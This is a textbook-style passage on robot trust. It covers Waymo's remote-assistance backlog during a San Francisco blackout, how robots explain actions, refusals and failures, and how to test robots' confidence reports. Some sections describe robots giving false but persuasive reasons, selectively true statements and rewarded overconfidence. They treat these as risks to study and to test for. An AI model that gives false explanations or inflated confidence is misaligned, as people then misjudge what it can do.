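A company can avoid relying on goodwill by paying people to answer requests for help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls this remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They give advice when a car requests it, and the car's software can reject that advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

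The software sometimes follows bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The office also asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to say, so outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity the assistants have.

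Waymo publishes the one-way delay on its connection, typically 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. These figures cover only how long a message takes to travel, not the time a car waits for an assistant to become free, which can be far longer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

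Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the first lights failed around noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above usual, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

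SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve the car in 63 cases. It also describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how driverless cars also took up the time of many people who had never agreed to help them. The city received 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

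The backlog can't explain every problem. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking the street near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., hours before the surge in requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed, which could have cut cars off from their assistants. Waymo told the regulator about slow answers but didn't mention lost connections.

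### How a queue forms

A manageable workload can quickly become a long queue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one assistant serves 40 cars and takes 30 seconds to answer a request. If each car asks once an hour, the assistant is busy a third of the time.

Now suppose that dark traffic lights make each car ask for help after every four minutes of driving. The assistant can still give only two answers a minute, so each of the 40 cars gets one every 20 minutes. A car therefore drives for four minutes and waits for 16. To keep up, the company would need about five assistants, or cars that asked about a fifth as often.

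Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A cautious rule that works for a small fleet can overload the assistants of a large one, even if every car follows it correctly.

Waymo made two main changes. Staff now receive an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. They can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a system for handling the most important problems first, but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

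### Home robots

A home robot can sometimes wait for help without blocking anyone. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it offered owners scheduled remote sessions in which an employee would guide the robot through a chore it hadn't learned. Appointments spread the employees' work over the day and give owners time to put away anything they don't want a stranger to see through the robot's cameras. They suit chores that can wait, such as folding laundry, but not problems that need immediate help, such as a robot stuck in a doorway.

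### Designing for busy helpers

Limiting how often each robot can ask for help protects someone who works with one robot, but an assistant who serves 40 can still face a growing queue even if every robot stays within its limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of requests each helper receives.

The robot's penalty for asking should also include the current waiting time. In the earlier example with two tables, guessing lost 1.2 on average and asking lost 1. If a queue raised the loss from asking to 1.5, the robot should guess. A crash is much worse than a box on the wrong table, so a car at a dark junction needs a safe alternative to both guessing and waiting in the road.

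Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that several companies design their cars to pull over when they can't communicate with an assistant in time. The countdown to such a manoeuvre should start when the robot sends its request, because every assistant may be busy even when the connection is perfect. Where possible, the robot should also ask before it reaches a place where waiting would cause trouble.

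People affected by a stopped robot need a separate way to reach the company. If their calls go to the same overloaded staff, callers will have the most trouble getting through when they most need help. The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* require companies to respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds.

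Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear a jam either. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Even with an assistant's permission, a car in the middle can't move until the one in front does. The assistants need to see the cars as a group and start with those whose movement would free the most traffic or let an ambulance through.

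When many robots ask the same question, one answer can serve them all, as when Waymo marks an area that has lost power. But a mistake in that answer would also affect all of them, and fewer requests leave more decisions to the robots. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a recall in November 2026 to correct how its cars handled manually controlled junctions. Reducing requests at such junctions is an improvement only if the cars can handle the junctions without help.

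A fix for one shared problem may also not help with the next one. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars caused traffic jams in a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. SFMTA has asked state regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. An office with ten delivery robots could run a small exercise by switching off the corridor lights, then checking how long each robot waits for an answer and whether people can still get past.

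## Explaining actions, refusals and failures

A person who finds the NAO standing still halfway across the room needs to know why before deciding whether to wait, help or carry the box themselves. The Palermo robot can give a reason because it links each action to the beliefs the action depends on. But a robot that justified every step would soon annoy people, and they would struggle to find the fact they needed if it listed everything it believed. Designers have to decide when the robot should explain itself and how much it should say. They also need to know whether its explanations help people make better decisions or only make them trust the robot more.

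### When people want an explanation

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 students and academics about an imaginary kitchen robot. In one scenario, a person asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. It leaves the cups on the table and goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the dishwasher while holding anything. Participants read several such descriptions, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted an explanation.

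Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their equation implies that 42% of people who felt no surprise wanted an explanation, compared with 89% of those at the midpoint. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so the result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Each scenario included an action the researchers expected people to find odd, so the survey provides little evidence about routine actions.

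Participants then rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Only the action | 1.53 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |

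If the NAO set off for its charger instead of the box, "I am walking to the charger" and "I am delivering the box" would belong to the two lowest-rated types of explanation. "My battery is too low to reach the desk" gives the key circumstance. The survey measured which explanations people liked but didn't test whether those explanations helped them understand the robot.

### Finding the surprising step and explaining it

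Wang and colleagues used these results to design two algorithms for BDI robots. One detects when an explanation is needed. For each action, the robot stores the actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it checks whether the user would expect each action to follow the one before. If not, the robot marks the action for explanation and adds it to the expected ones.

Suppose the NAO plans to stand up, walk to the charger, charge, and then fetch the box. The user expects it to walk to the box after standing up, so the robot explains why it is going to the charger. The next time, it goes to the charger without explaining. A robot that starts with no stored expectations explains every step once. Designers can avoid this by storing common pairs of actions in advance, such as opening a door and walking through it, and they can keep a separate record for each user.

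With this method, the robot explains an action only once, even if the person has forgotten the explanation. The method also doesn't account for why the robot is acting, so a robot that had once explained a trip to the charger would not explain the next one, even if the cause was a fault. A refusal would need a separate trigger, because a robot that turns down a task has no next action to check.

The other algorithm writes the explanation. In a BDI program, a small plan can belong to a larger one with conditions of its own. The algorithm takes three steps:

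1. It collects the conditions of the larger plans that led to the current one.
2. Starting with the surprising action, it looks through the rest of the plan for an action that changes one of those conditions.
3. It reports the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In the box case, the NAO might have a "prepare for delivery" plan, which applies when the battery is below its limit and includes the smaller plan for charging. Charging is the first action that changes the battery level, so the robot would explain that its battery is below the limit and that it is walking to the charger to charge, but would leave out the later walk to the box. If no remaining action changes a condition, however, the algorithm reports the rest of the plan, and survey participants gave lower ratings to explanations with unnecessary detail.

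Wang and colleagues built both algorithms in Jason, the language of the Palermo robot, but did not test them with people.

### Why this and not that?

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "Why did you do this instead of that?" *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a program that generates such answers from a tree of goals, choices and actions.

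In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee, so it picks up its staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks only why it picked up its card, the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

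If the person asks why the robot took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer is only that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

To shorten the answer, the program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate. It leaves out goals above that point because they apply to both actions. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those if they had seemed odd. The shortened answer contains mostly the conditions and preferences that decided between the two actions. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the answers for every alternative that was possible at that point.

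Winikoff tested the program on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer.

In an online experiment, Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, using answers from 104 people. Each person read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

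Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. One contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which participants may have wanted to know. Winikoff therefore suggests letting the user name the alternative.

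The experiment measured trust and confidence but didn't record whether people chose to use either system. Because both systems were trustworthy, it also couldn't test whether explanations help people notice a bad action. Winikoff cites an earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues that came closer to testing judgement. In that study, contrastive explanations from automated vehicles made people better at assigning accountability for collisions and near misses but didn't significantly improve understanding.

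### Three explanations for one box

Suppose the NAO lifts a box of books a few centimetres, measures the load and puts the box down again. The person asks why it didn't bring the box to the desk.

| Explanation | What the robot tells the person |
|---|---|
| Bare justification | "The box is too heavy." |
| Contrastive | "I can lift the box, but it is too heavy for me to carry while walking." |
| With a next step | "I can lift the box, but it is too heavy for me to carry while walking. If you take out half the books, I can bring the rest." |

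The bare justification is true, but it may puzzle someone who has just watched the robot lift the box. The contrastive version explains the difference between what the robot did and what the person expected, but neither version includes instructions for the person.

The next step can change the decision. In the earlier example, a delivered box was worth 10, a dropped one −20, and carrying it oneself 6. If the robot has a 0.97 chance of delivering the lighter box, delegating is worth 9.1 on average. If the person doesn't need the other books today and the effort of taking them out subtracts 1, they gain 8.1, which is more than the 6 they would get from carrying the full box themselves.

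Before making this offer, the robot should simulate the delivery with the lighter box. If half the books were still too heavy, the person would do the unpacking and the robot might drop the box anyway.

A robot's justification for a failure can be too bare to be useful. When a piece of plastic jammed the gripper of the Fetch robot built by Thierauf and colleagues, the robot reported, "I cannot fetch the screw because grasping does not grasp." It could explain that its gripper was jammed only if someone had already labelled its record of similar failures.

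### From calibration to trust ratings

Like a good confidence report, a good explanation may lower trust. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied trust calibration in an early experiment on robots' explanations. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that explain themselves, and lists increasing trust and helping users make good decisions as separate reasons for such research.

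Many later experiments have measured only trust. One exception is a 2022 study by Chiou and colleagues, cited by Wang, Calandra and Klös. It compared robots that always explained themselves, did so on request, or never did during a virtual search-and-rescue task, and found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

### A robot that thinks aloud

The Palermo group has studied a robot that voices its inner speech, so that people can hear it working through a problem. Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) argued in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* that voicing inner speech could affect trust by making a robot easier to understand and more humanlike.

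In *What robots want?* (2021), Pipitone and Chella had one person set a lunch table with a Pepper robot in 60 trials, half with the robot's inner speech spoken aloud and half without inner speech. Two-thirds of the trials included a problem, such as a request that broke the rules of etiquette. The robot completed 26 of 30 trials with inner speech and 18 of 30 without it. The participant could follow its decisions in 28 trials with inner speech and 12 without. But the robot took an average of 59 seconds to start an action with inner speech, compared with 4 seconds without it.

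The talking robot consulted the person as well as thinking aloud, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. When the participant wanted the napkin on the fork, against etiquette, the talking robot asked whether they were sure. After they confirmed, it agreed to put the napkin there, and the researchers counted a success. The quiet robot would either refuse or put the napkin there without asking, and the researchers counted both as failures, so the same placement could be a success or a failure. The study suggests that asking helps to settle conflicts, but it can't separate the effect of asking from that of thinking aloud.

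Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, reported that people trusted the robot Pepper more after setting a virtual table with it while it talked to itself. The study had no control group because the pandemic had delayed recruitment, so the increase in trust could have come simply from meeting the robot.

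*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who heard the robot's inner speech with 18 who heard only its ordinary remarks. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 65.6 to 74.5 with inner speech and from 67.8 to 76.4 without it, so the gains were almost identical (p = 0.94 for the difference). None of the participants had met a robot in person before, and the researchers suggest that the novelty raised trust in both groups. Many people dropped out of the control group, so the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

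Inner speech did make the robot seem more alive and more intelligent. Ratings of its intelligence rose from 3.89 to 4.18 out of 5 with inner speech and fell from 4.16 to 4.02 without it. However, much of what the robot said aloud was personal comment, such as a remark that a knife could never hurt it, so the experiment is a weak test of explanations that tell people what a robot can do.

The same group, Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025), later studied decisions instead of trust. Participants cared for a suffering person in a virtual game alongside a robot, and the researchers used their decisions to judge whether the robot's inner speech made participants more aware of that person's needs. They described the results as promising but preliminary.

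### Giving a reason for a refusal

A robot that refuses a request may lose trust even if it is right to refuse. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested this in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, each player called their robot teammate to help with a fire, and it declined. It told 19 players "I'm busy" and explained to the other 19 that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both groups, the robot became available again after 30 seconds and the game continued in the same way.

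Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points:

| Robot's answer | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost fully by the end. The difference between the groups at that point was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Some of this difference may be due to tone, since "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative.

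A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides much weaker support. Average trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the difference of 0.6 points is almost no evidence that the explanation helped.

The game also required players to use the robot for some fires, so the results don't show whether the explanation would have made anyone more willing to call it. Players also couldn't see the person the robot was helping, so they couldn't tell that its reason was true and not an excuse.

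### Errors and choices

The content of an explanation affects which kind of trust recovers. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual guide through a simulated military area, half with a robot guide and half with a human one. In each of two missions, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. After one, the guide blamed an error, saying, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route to save time, although it knew this exposed the student to danger.

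Students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on five-point scales:

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
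| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The researchers found the same pattern for human and robot guides. When the guide had taken a risk deliberately, the explanation made it seem even less benevolent. This is reasonable, since students had learned that the guide would put speed ahead of their safety.

The rise in perceived ability after the error is harder to justify. A guide with a weak sensor may well miss the next explosive too, and it never said it had fixed the problem. Some students blamed only the sensor and not the guide, although a robot can't navigate well without detecting what is in front of it. Kox and colleagues also suggest that admitting the failure worked as an apology.

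Every student heard an explanation after each explosion, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the mission went on. The students also had orders to stay close to the guide, so the study measured how they rated it, not whether they would have chosen to follow it. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to whether students said they would take the guide on another mission.

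### Reporting a fault

Thierauf and colleagues compared five ways for their Fetch robot to deal with the jammed gripper. Twenty people watched videos in which someone told the robot to pick up a container called a caddy. After each video, they rated how willing they would be to rely on the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the robot did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Failed without comment | 2.33 |
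| Failed, then reported that it couldn't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed, then reported that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| Warned that it couldn't pick things up, then scooped up the caddy when told to | 4.01 |
| Gave the same warning, proposed scooping and did it | 4.53 |

The last three robots each scored significantly higher than either of the first two. Those three did not differ significantly from one another, although viewers most often gave first place to the robot with its own solution.

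All participants saw the silent failure first, which might have affected its rating. The other videos came in random order, so the comparison between the two robots that reported their failure afterwards is more reliable. Both failed in the same way, but the one that explained the cause scored about 1.1 points higher.

Some of that increase is reasonable. A person who knows the gripper is jammed can clear it, and one viewer commented that knowing the reason might make the robot easier to troubleshoot. Viewers had also watched a researcher fit the piece of plastic, so they knew the explanation was true. But they were rating videos and never had to give the robot a job.

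### Persuasive explanations

A fluent explanation might raise trust whether or not the robot deserves it. Suppose the NAO drops a box and explains that the box was slippery. If this is true, its chance of delivering the next box might be 0.9, so delegating again is worth 7 points, compared with 6 for carrying the box oneself. But if the real cause is a worn grip and the chance is only 0.4, delegating is worth −8. A person who believes the false explanation and delegates again then scores, on average, 14 points less than by carrying the box. A questionnaire given straight after the explanation would show the same rise in trust in both cases.

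Several findings support this worry. Students in the military simulation rated the guide's ability higher after it admitted to a weak sensor. Players in the firefighting game regained their trust after being given a reason they couldn't check. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot repaired trust best by blaming outside causes. A designer who wants high ratings therefore has a reason to have the robot blame the box. A robot's words can also influence what people do. Webb and colleagues cite a simulated emergency by Robinette and colleagues in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust after a failure affected how many people followed it out of a building.

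A robot can also gain trust by communicating more. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that people rated a robot higher on trust and intelligence when it used a language model to communicate more actively. Verbal feedback could also make the team more efficient, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

Explanations don't always increase trust. Inner speech made Pepper seem more intelligent but not more trustworthy. In Winikoff's experiment, full explanations sometimes left people less confident than no explanation did. Winikoff also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. The guide that admitted to choosing a dangerous route seemed less benevolent afterwards.

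People therefore do respond to the content of explanations. This protects them when a robot truthfully reveals a bad priority, but not when it gives an attractive but false reason. Their response could also reward dishonesty, since the guide would have kept more trust by blaming a sensor error for the risk it took deliberately.

None of the experiments on refusals, errors or faults compared true explanations with false ones. Researchers could do this with robots that drop boxes either because the box is slippery or because the robot's grip is worn. They would tell half the participants the true reason and the rest the false one, then ask them whether to delegate the next box. If explanations work by informing people, participants told the true reason should delegate more often after a slippery box than after a worn grip. If participants delegate equally often whatever the reason, the explanations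 are not helping them distinguish the two cases.

The risk that a robot gives a false reason also depends on how it produces its explanations. A BDI robot can base its explanation on the beliefs it used to choose the action, although those beliefs may be wrong or leave out the real cause. A language model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in the choice. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) asks how adding language models to BDI agents affects the reliability of their explanations, and whether reliable explanations are always possible.

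## Testing whether the robot's account of itself can be relied on

When a robot reports its own chance of success, the person has to judge whether the report is accurate, as well as whether the robot can do the task (in the NAO's case, carry the box). The robot itself supplies the evidence. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct, because the competence people perceive may not match what the system can do.

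A robot's confidence report is a prediction, so people can check it against what happens. If they had to take the robot's word, the central objection to trustee-side assessment, that the robot's account of itself may be unreliable, would be decisive. One delivery is weak evidence, since a robot with a true 90% chance of success still drops about one box in ten, but a long record can show that its reports are wrong.

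### Ways to check a report

The most direct check is to compare the robot's reports with what happens. The comparison covers only the conditions in which it was made, and a software update can make it outdated. Ordinary use also hides some mistakes. If the robot wrongly says it can't carry a box, the person carries it, and nobody finds out that the robot could have done it.

Outsiders can run the comparison instead of the manufacturer, which has an interest in choosing easy boxes. But outsiders may make the same mistakes as the robot, especially if they use similar software, and agreement between assessors is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three language models predict the results of programming tasks before any work began. All three made the same prediction for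 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

The person can also combine the report with their own experience. Suppose they give a report of 90% the same weight as ten past deliveries, so it counts as nine successes and one drop. If they have seen the robot deliver two similar boxes and drop four, the combined estimate is 11/16, or about 0.69, which is below the 0.87 threshold for delegating. The weight is difficult to choose, and should depend on how accurate the robot's earlier reports were. Most people also see too few deliveries to correct a bad report quickly.

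### Why a report can be wrong

Suppose the NAO reports a 98% chance of success and then drops the box. The report may have been right, since two boxes in 100 should fall, or the camera may have misread the marker this once. Honest errors like these should leave the average success rate close to 98% over many deliveries.

If a robot's self-model is wrong, for example because its weight limit is too high, the robot accurately reports what the model contains but repeats the same error until the designers correct the limit.

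A system may also report too much confidence, without any intent to deceive, because its training or its designers reward it for sounding capable. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that scoring a language model's answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. They also distinguish calibration from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as people want. A robot could follow every instruction and still be badly overconfident.

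Mirsky and colleagues distinguish unreliability from strategic deception and warn that true statements can mislead when they are selective. For example, the NAO could truthfully report a full battery and a clear floor but leave out that its grip is worn.

The robot's errors in judging its abilities give some clues about their cause. Errors from a wrong weight limit should cluster among heavy boxes, while training that rewarded confidence should produce overestimates on many unrelated tasks. But a self-model with several limits set too high would produce much the same pattern, so testers also need to know how the developers trained the system and what they rewarded.

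### What wrong reports cost

Reports can be useful without being perfect. Suppose the person has 100 boxes to move, 70 easy and 30 hard. The robot delivers 98% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. As before, a delivered box is worth 10, a dropped one is worth −20, and one the person carries is worth 6. Delegating is therefore worth 9.4 on average for an easy box and −11 for a hard one.

| What the person does | Easy boxes | Hard boxes | Total |
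|---|---|---|---|
| Carries every box | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Delegates every box | 658 | −330 | 328 |
| Follows perfect reports | 658 | 180 | 838 |

Perfect reports add 238 points compared with carrying everything. Each hard box that the robot wrongly calls easy reduces this gain by 17 points, the difference between 6 and −11, so 14 such errors eliminate it.

When the robot wrongly calls an easy box hard, the person loses only 3.4 points, because they carry a box that the robot could have delivered. With 21 such errors, the person loses about 71 points and still finishes with 767. A tester who only counted errors would prefer the robot that made 14, although the person scores 167 points less with it. With these payoffs, the person needs stronger evidence to believe "I can carry it" than to believe "I can't."

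### A test procedure

A buyer or an independent laboratory could test the NAO's reports in five steps:

1. **Collect reports and outcomes.** Record the stated chance of success before each attempt. Have the robot try every box, including those it would refuse, with a soft floor and nothing fragile inside.
2. **Compare stated and actual success rates.** Group similar reports together and check whether they are calibrated.
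3. **Score the reports.** Use a measure that penalises both false confidence and needless doubt, then work out what following the reports would be worth to the user.
4. **Change the conditions.** Try glossy boxes, low light, a worn grip and a different building, and check whether the reports change along with the success rate.
5. **Test with people.** Find out whether the reports lead them to delegate the right boxes.

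The first step needs failures as well as successes, and *VLAConf* likewise uses both to turn its signal into a probability. Testers should also include requests that no robot could carry out, such as the instruction in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* to put a chair inside a mug.

The number of trials needed depends on what the testers want to establish. To be 95% confident that the robot's success rate with "easy" boxes is above 0.87, they would need to see 21 deliveries without a drop, or at most one drop in 34.

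Testing under changed conditions matters because a good record can quickly become misleading. Suppose a worn grip reduces the robot's success rate with easy boxes to 60%, but the robot still reports 98%. Delegating one of these boxes now loses 2 points on average. A person who followed the reports for all 100 boxes would earn 40 points instead of the expected 838.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome:

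Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the reported chance of success, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and reporting 50% every time gives 0.25. If the robot reports a 98% chance of delivering a box, that attempt contributes 0.0004 if it delivers the box and 0.96 if it drops it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that this measure suits confidence reports because it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by stating the true probability. A robot with a 30% chance of delivering a hard box averages 0.21 if it reports 30%, but 0.67 if it reports 98%.

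The next table gives the average results for five versions of the robot. The person delegates whenever the reported chance is above 0.87.

| What the robot reports | Brier score | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance for every box | 0.077 | 838 |
| 98% for 14 of the hard boxes, otherwise the truth | 0.141 | 600 |
| 30% for 21 of the easy boxes, otherwise the truth | 0.174 | 767 |
| 78% for every box | 0.174 | 600 |
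| 98% for every box | 0.215 | 328 |

The robot that reports 78% for every box is calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish easy boxes from hard ones. A test therefore also needs to measure discrimination, for example with the AUC.

The Brier score also ranks the robot with 14 dangerous errors above the one with 21 cautious errors, although the cautious robot is worth more to this person. The score doesn't include the damage from a dropped box. Testers should also report the person's total payoff, and recalculate it for users with different payoffs.

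### Who records the outcomes?

All these measures depend on knowing whether each attempt succeeded. Reviewing thousands of videos takes time, so developers increasingly use AI models instead, which also make mistakes.

*Guardian* (2025) describes a detector that correctly identified 91% of successful movements and 76% of failed ones. If it were equally accurate on the NAO's deliveries, it would record a success rate of about 44% for hard boxes, where the true rate is 30%, and about 90% for easy boxes, where the true rate is 98%. A robot that reported the true rates would then appear too pessimistic about hard boxes and overconfident about easy ones.

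Judging whether a robot succeeded is especially difficult when success depends on physical contact. *FailBench* (2026) tested models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. On assembly tasks that involved a lot of contact, no model exceeded 0.60 balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. Guessing would give 0.50.

A judge that works well on one robot may also do worse on another. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that the judge had an AUC of 0.993 on new attempts by a robot model from its training data, but 0.890 on robots from unfamiliar laboratories. The general model that Chen started from scored 0.900 on the unfamiliar robots, so the extra training did not help there.

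The robot's own check of whether it succeeded is no more reliable. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied simulated attempts that a robot had wrongly logged as successes. Data from the robot's joints revealed almost all of these errors when the task was to pass a cube from one arm to the other, but only some when it was to insert a peg. Finding most of the remaining peg errors required a camera-based detector.

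A person can check the robot's report of a box delivery by looking at the desk. This takes a few seconds per delivery, so someone can check every box in a test of 100.

### What to measure at each stage

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), suggests measures for the three stages mentioned earlier and for a fourth, in which the robot interprets the person's response:

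| Stage | Examples of what to measure | Check in the box case |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assesses itself | Match between confidence and performance; predicted and actual completion time | Does it deliver 98% of the boxes it rates at 98%? |
| The robot communicates | Truthfulness, content, length and delay | Does the message mention the worn grip? |
| The person understands | What they notice, what they take it to mean, and how they use it | Does the person carry the hard boxes? |
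| The robot interprets the person's response | Accuracy of its predictions about the person; corrections and takeovers | Does it notice that the person misunderstood? |

Norton and colleagues divide human understanding into perception, comprehension and projection. To test perception, they suggest asking the person to repeat the message, as pilots do with air traffic controllers. A louder voice would help someone who misheard, but not someone who repeats "fair confidence" correctly and thinks it means that the robot will probably succeed, which is a failure of comprehension. Nor would it help someone who knows what the phrase means but still gives the robot the wrong box, which is a failure of projection.

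For the self-assessment, they also suggest plotting the robot's success rate on the tasks it accepts against how many it rejects. If the NAO accepts every box, it delivers about 78% of them. If it rejects the 30 hard ones, it delivers 98% of the rest. A buyer can use the curve to see how much work they would have to take back to reach a given success rate. Another of their measures adds up rewards for correct decisions, incorrect decisions and refusals, much as the totals in the box example do.

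Norton and colleagues offer their list of measures as a starting point and say that some still lack robust experimental validation. The list is more useful for finding where an exchange went wrong than for grading a robot overall.

### A second-level check

A robot can use its record to learn when its predictions tend to be wrong. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds such a check to assumption-alignment tracking, which predicts whether a robot will succeed by comparing current conditions with past runs. The added second-level assessment estimates the probability that this prediction is correct.

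It uses four pieces of information:

- how different the current readings are from the most similar ones in the training data
- how likely the first-level assessment considers the outcome it predicts
- how much of the predicted total time the robot has already used
- how much of the task it has completed

(In the paper's summary, the time measure is a comparison with the performance standard, but the formula uses the predicted total.) A random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, learns from past predictions how these four values relate to mistakes.

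Suppose the NAO predicts that it will deliver a glossy box, but it has never carried one. Because this task differs greatly from its past experience, the second-level assessment could give the prediction only a 60% chance of being correct. The robot should then report a 60% chance of success. If it had predicted failure, also with a 60% chance of being correct, the chance of success would be 40%.

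Cao and colleagues tested the method on the simulated vehicle and the real Sawyer arm from the earlier work. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated and actual rates across ten bands of predictions.

| Task and method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first level | 0.916 | 9.2% |
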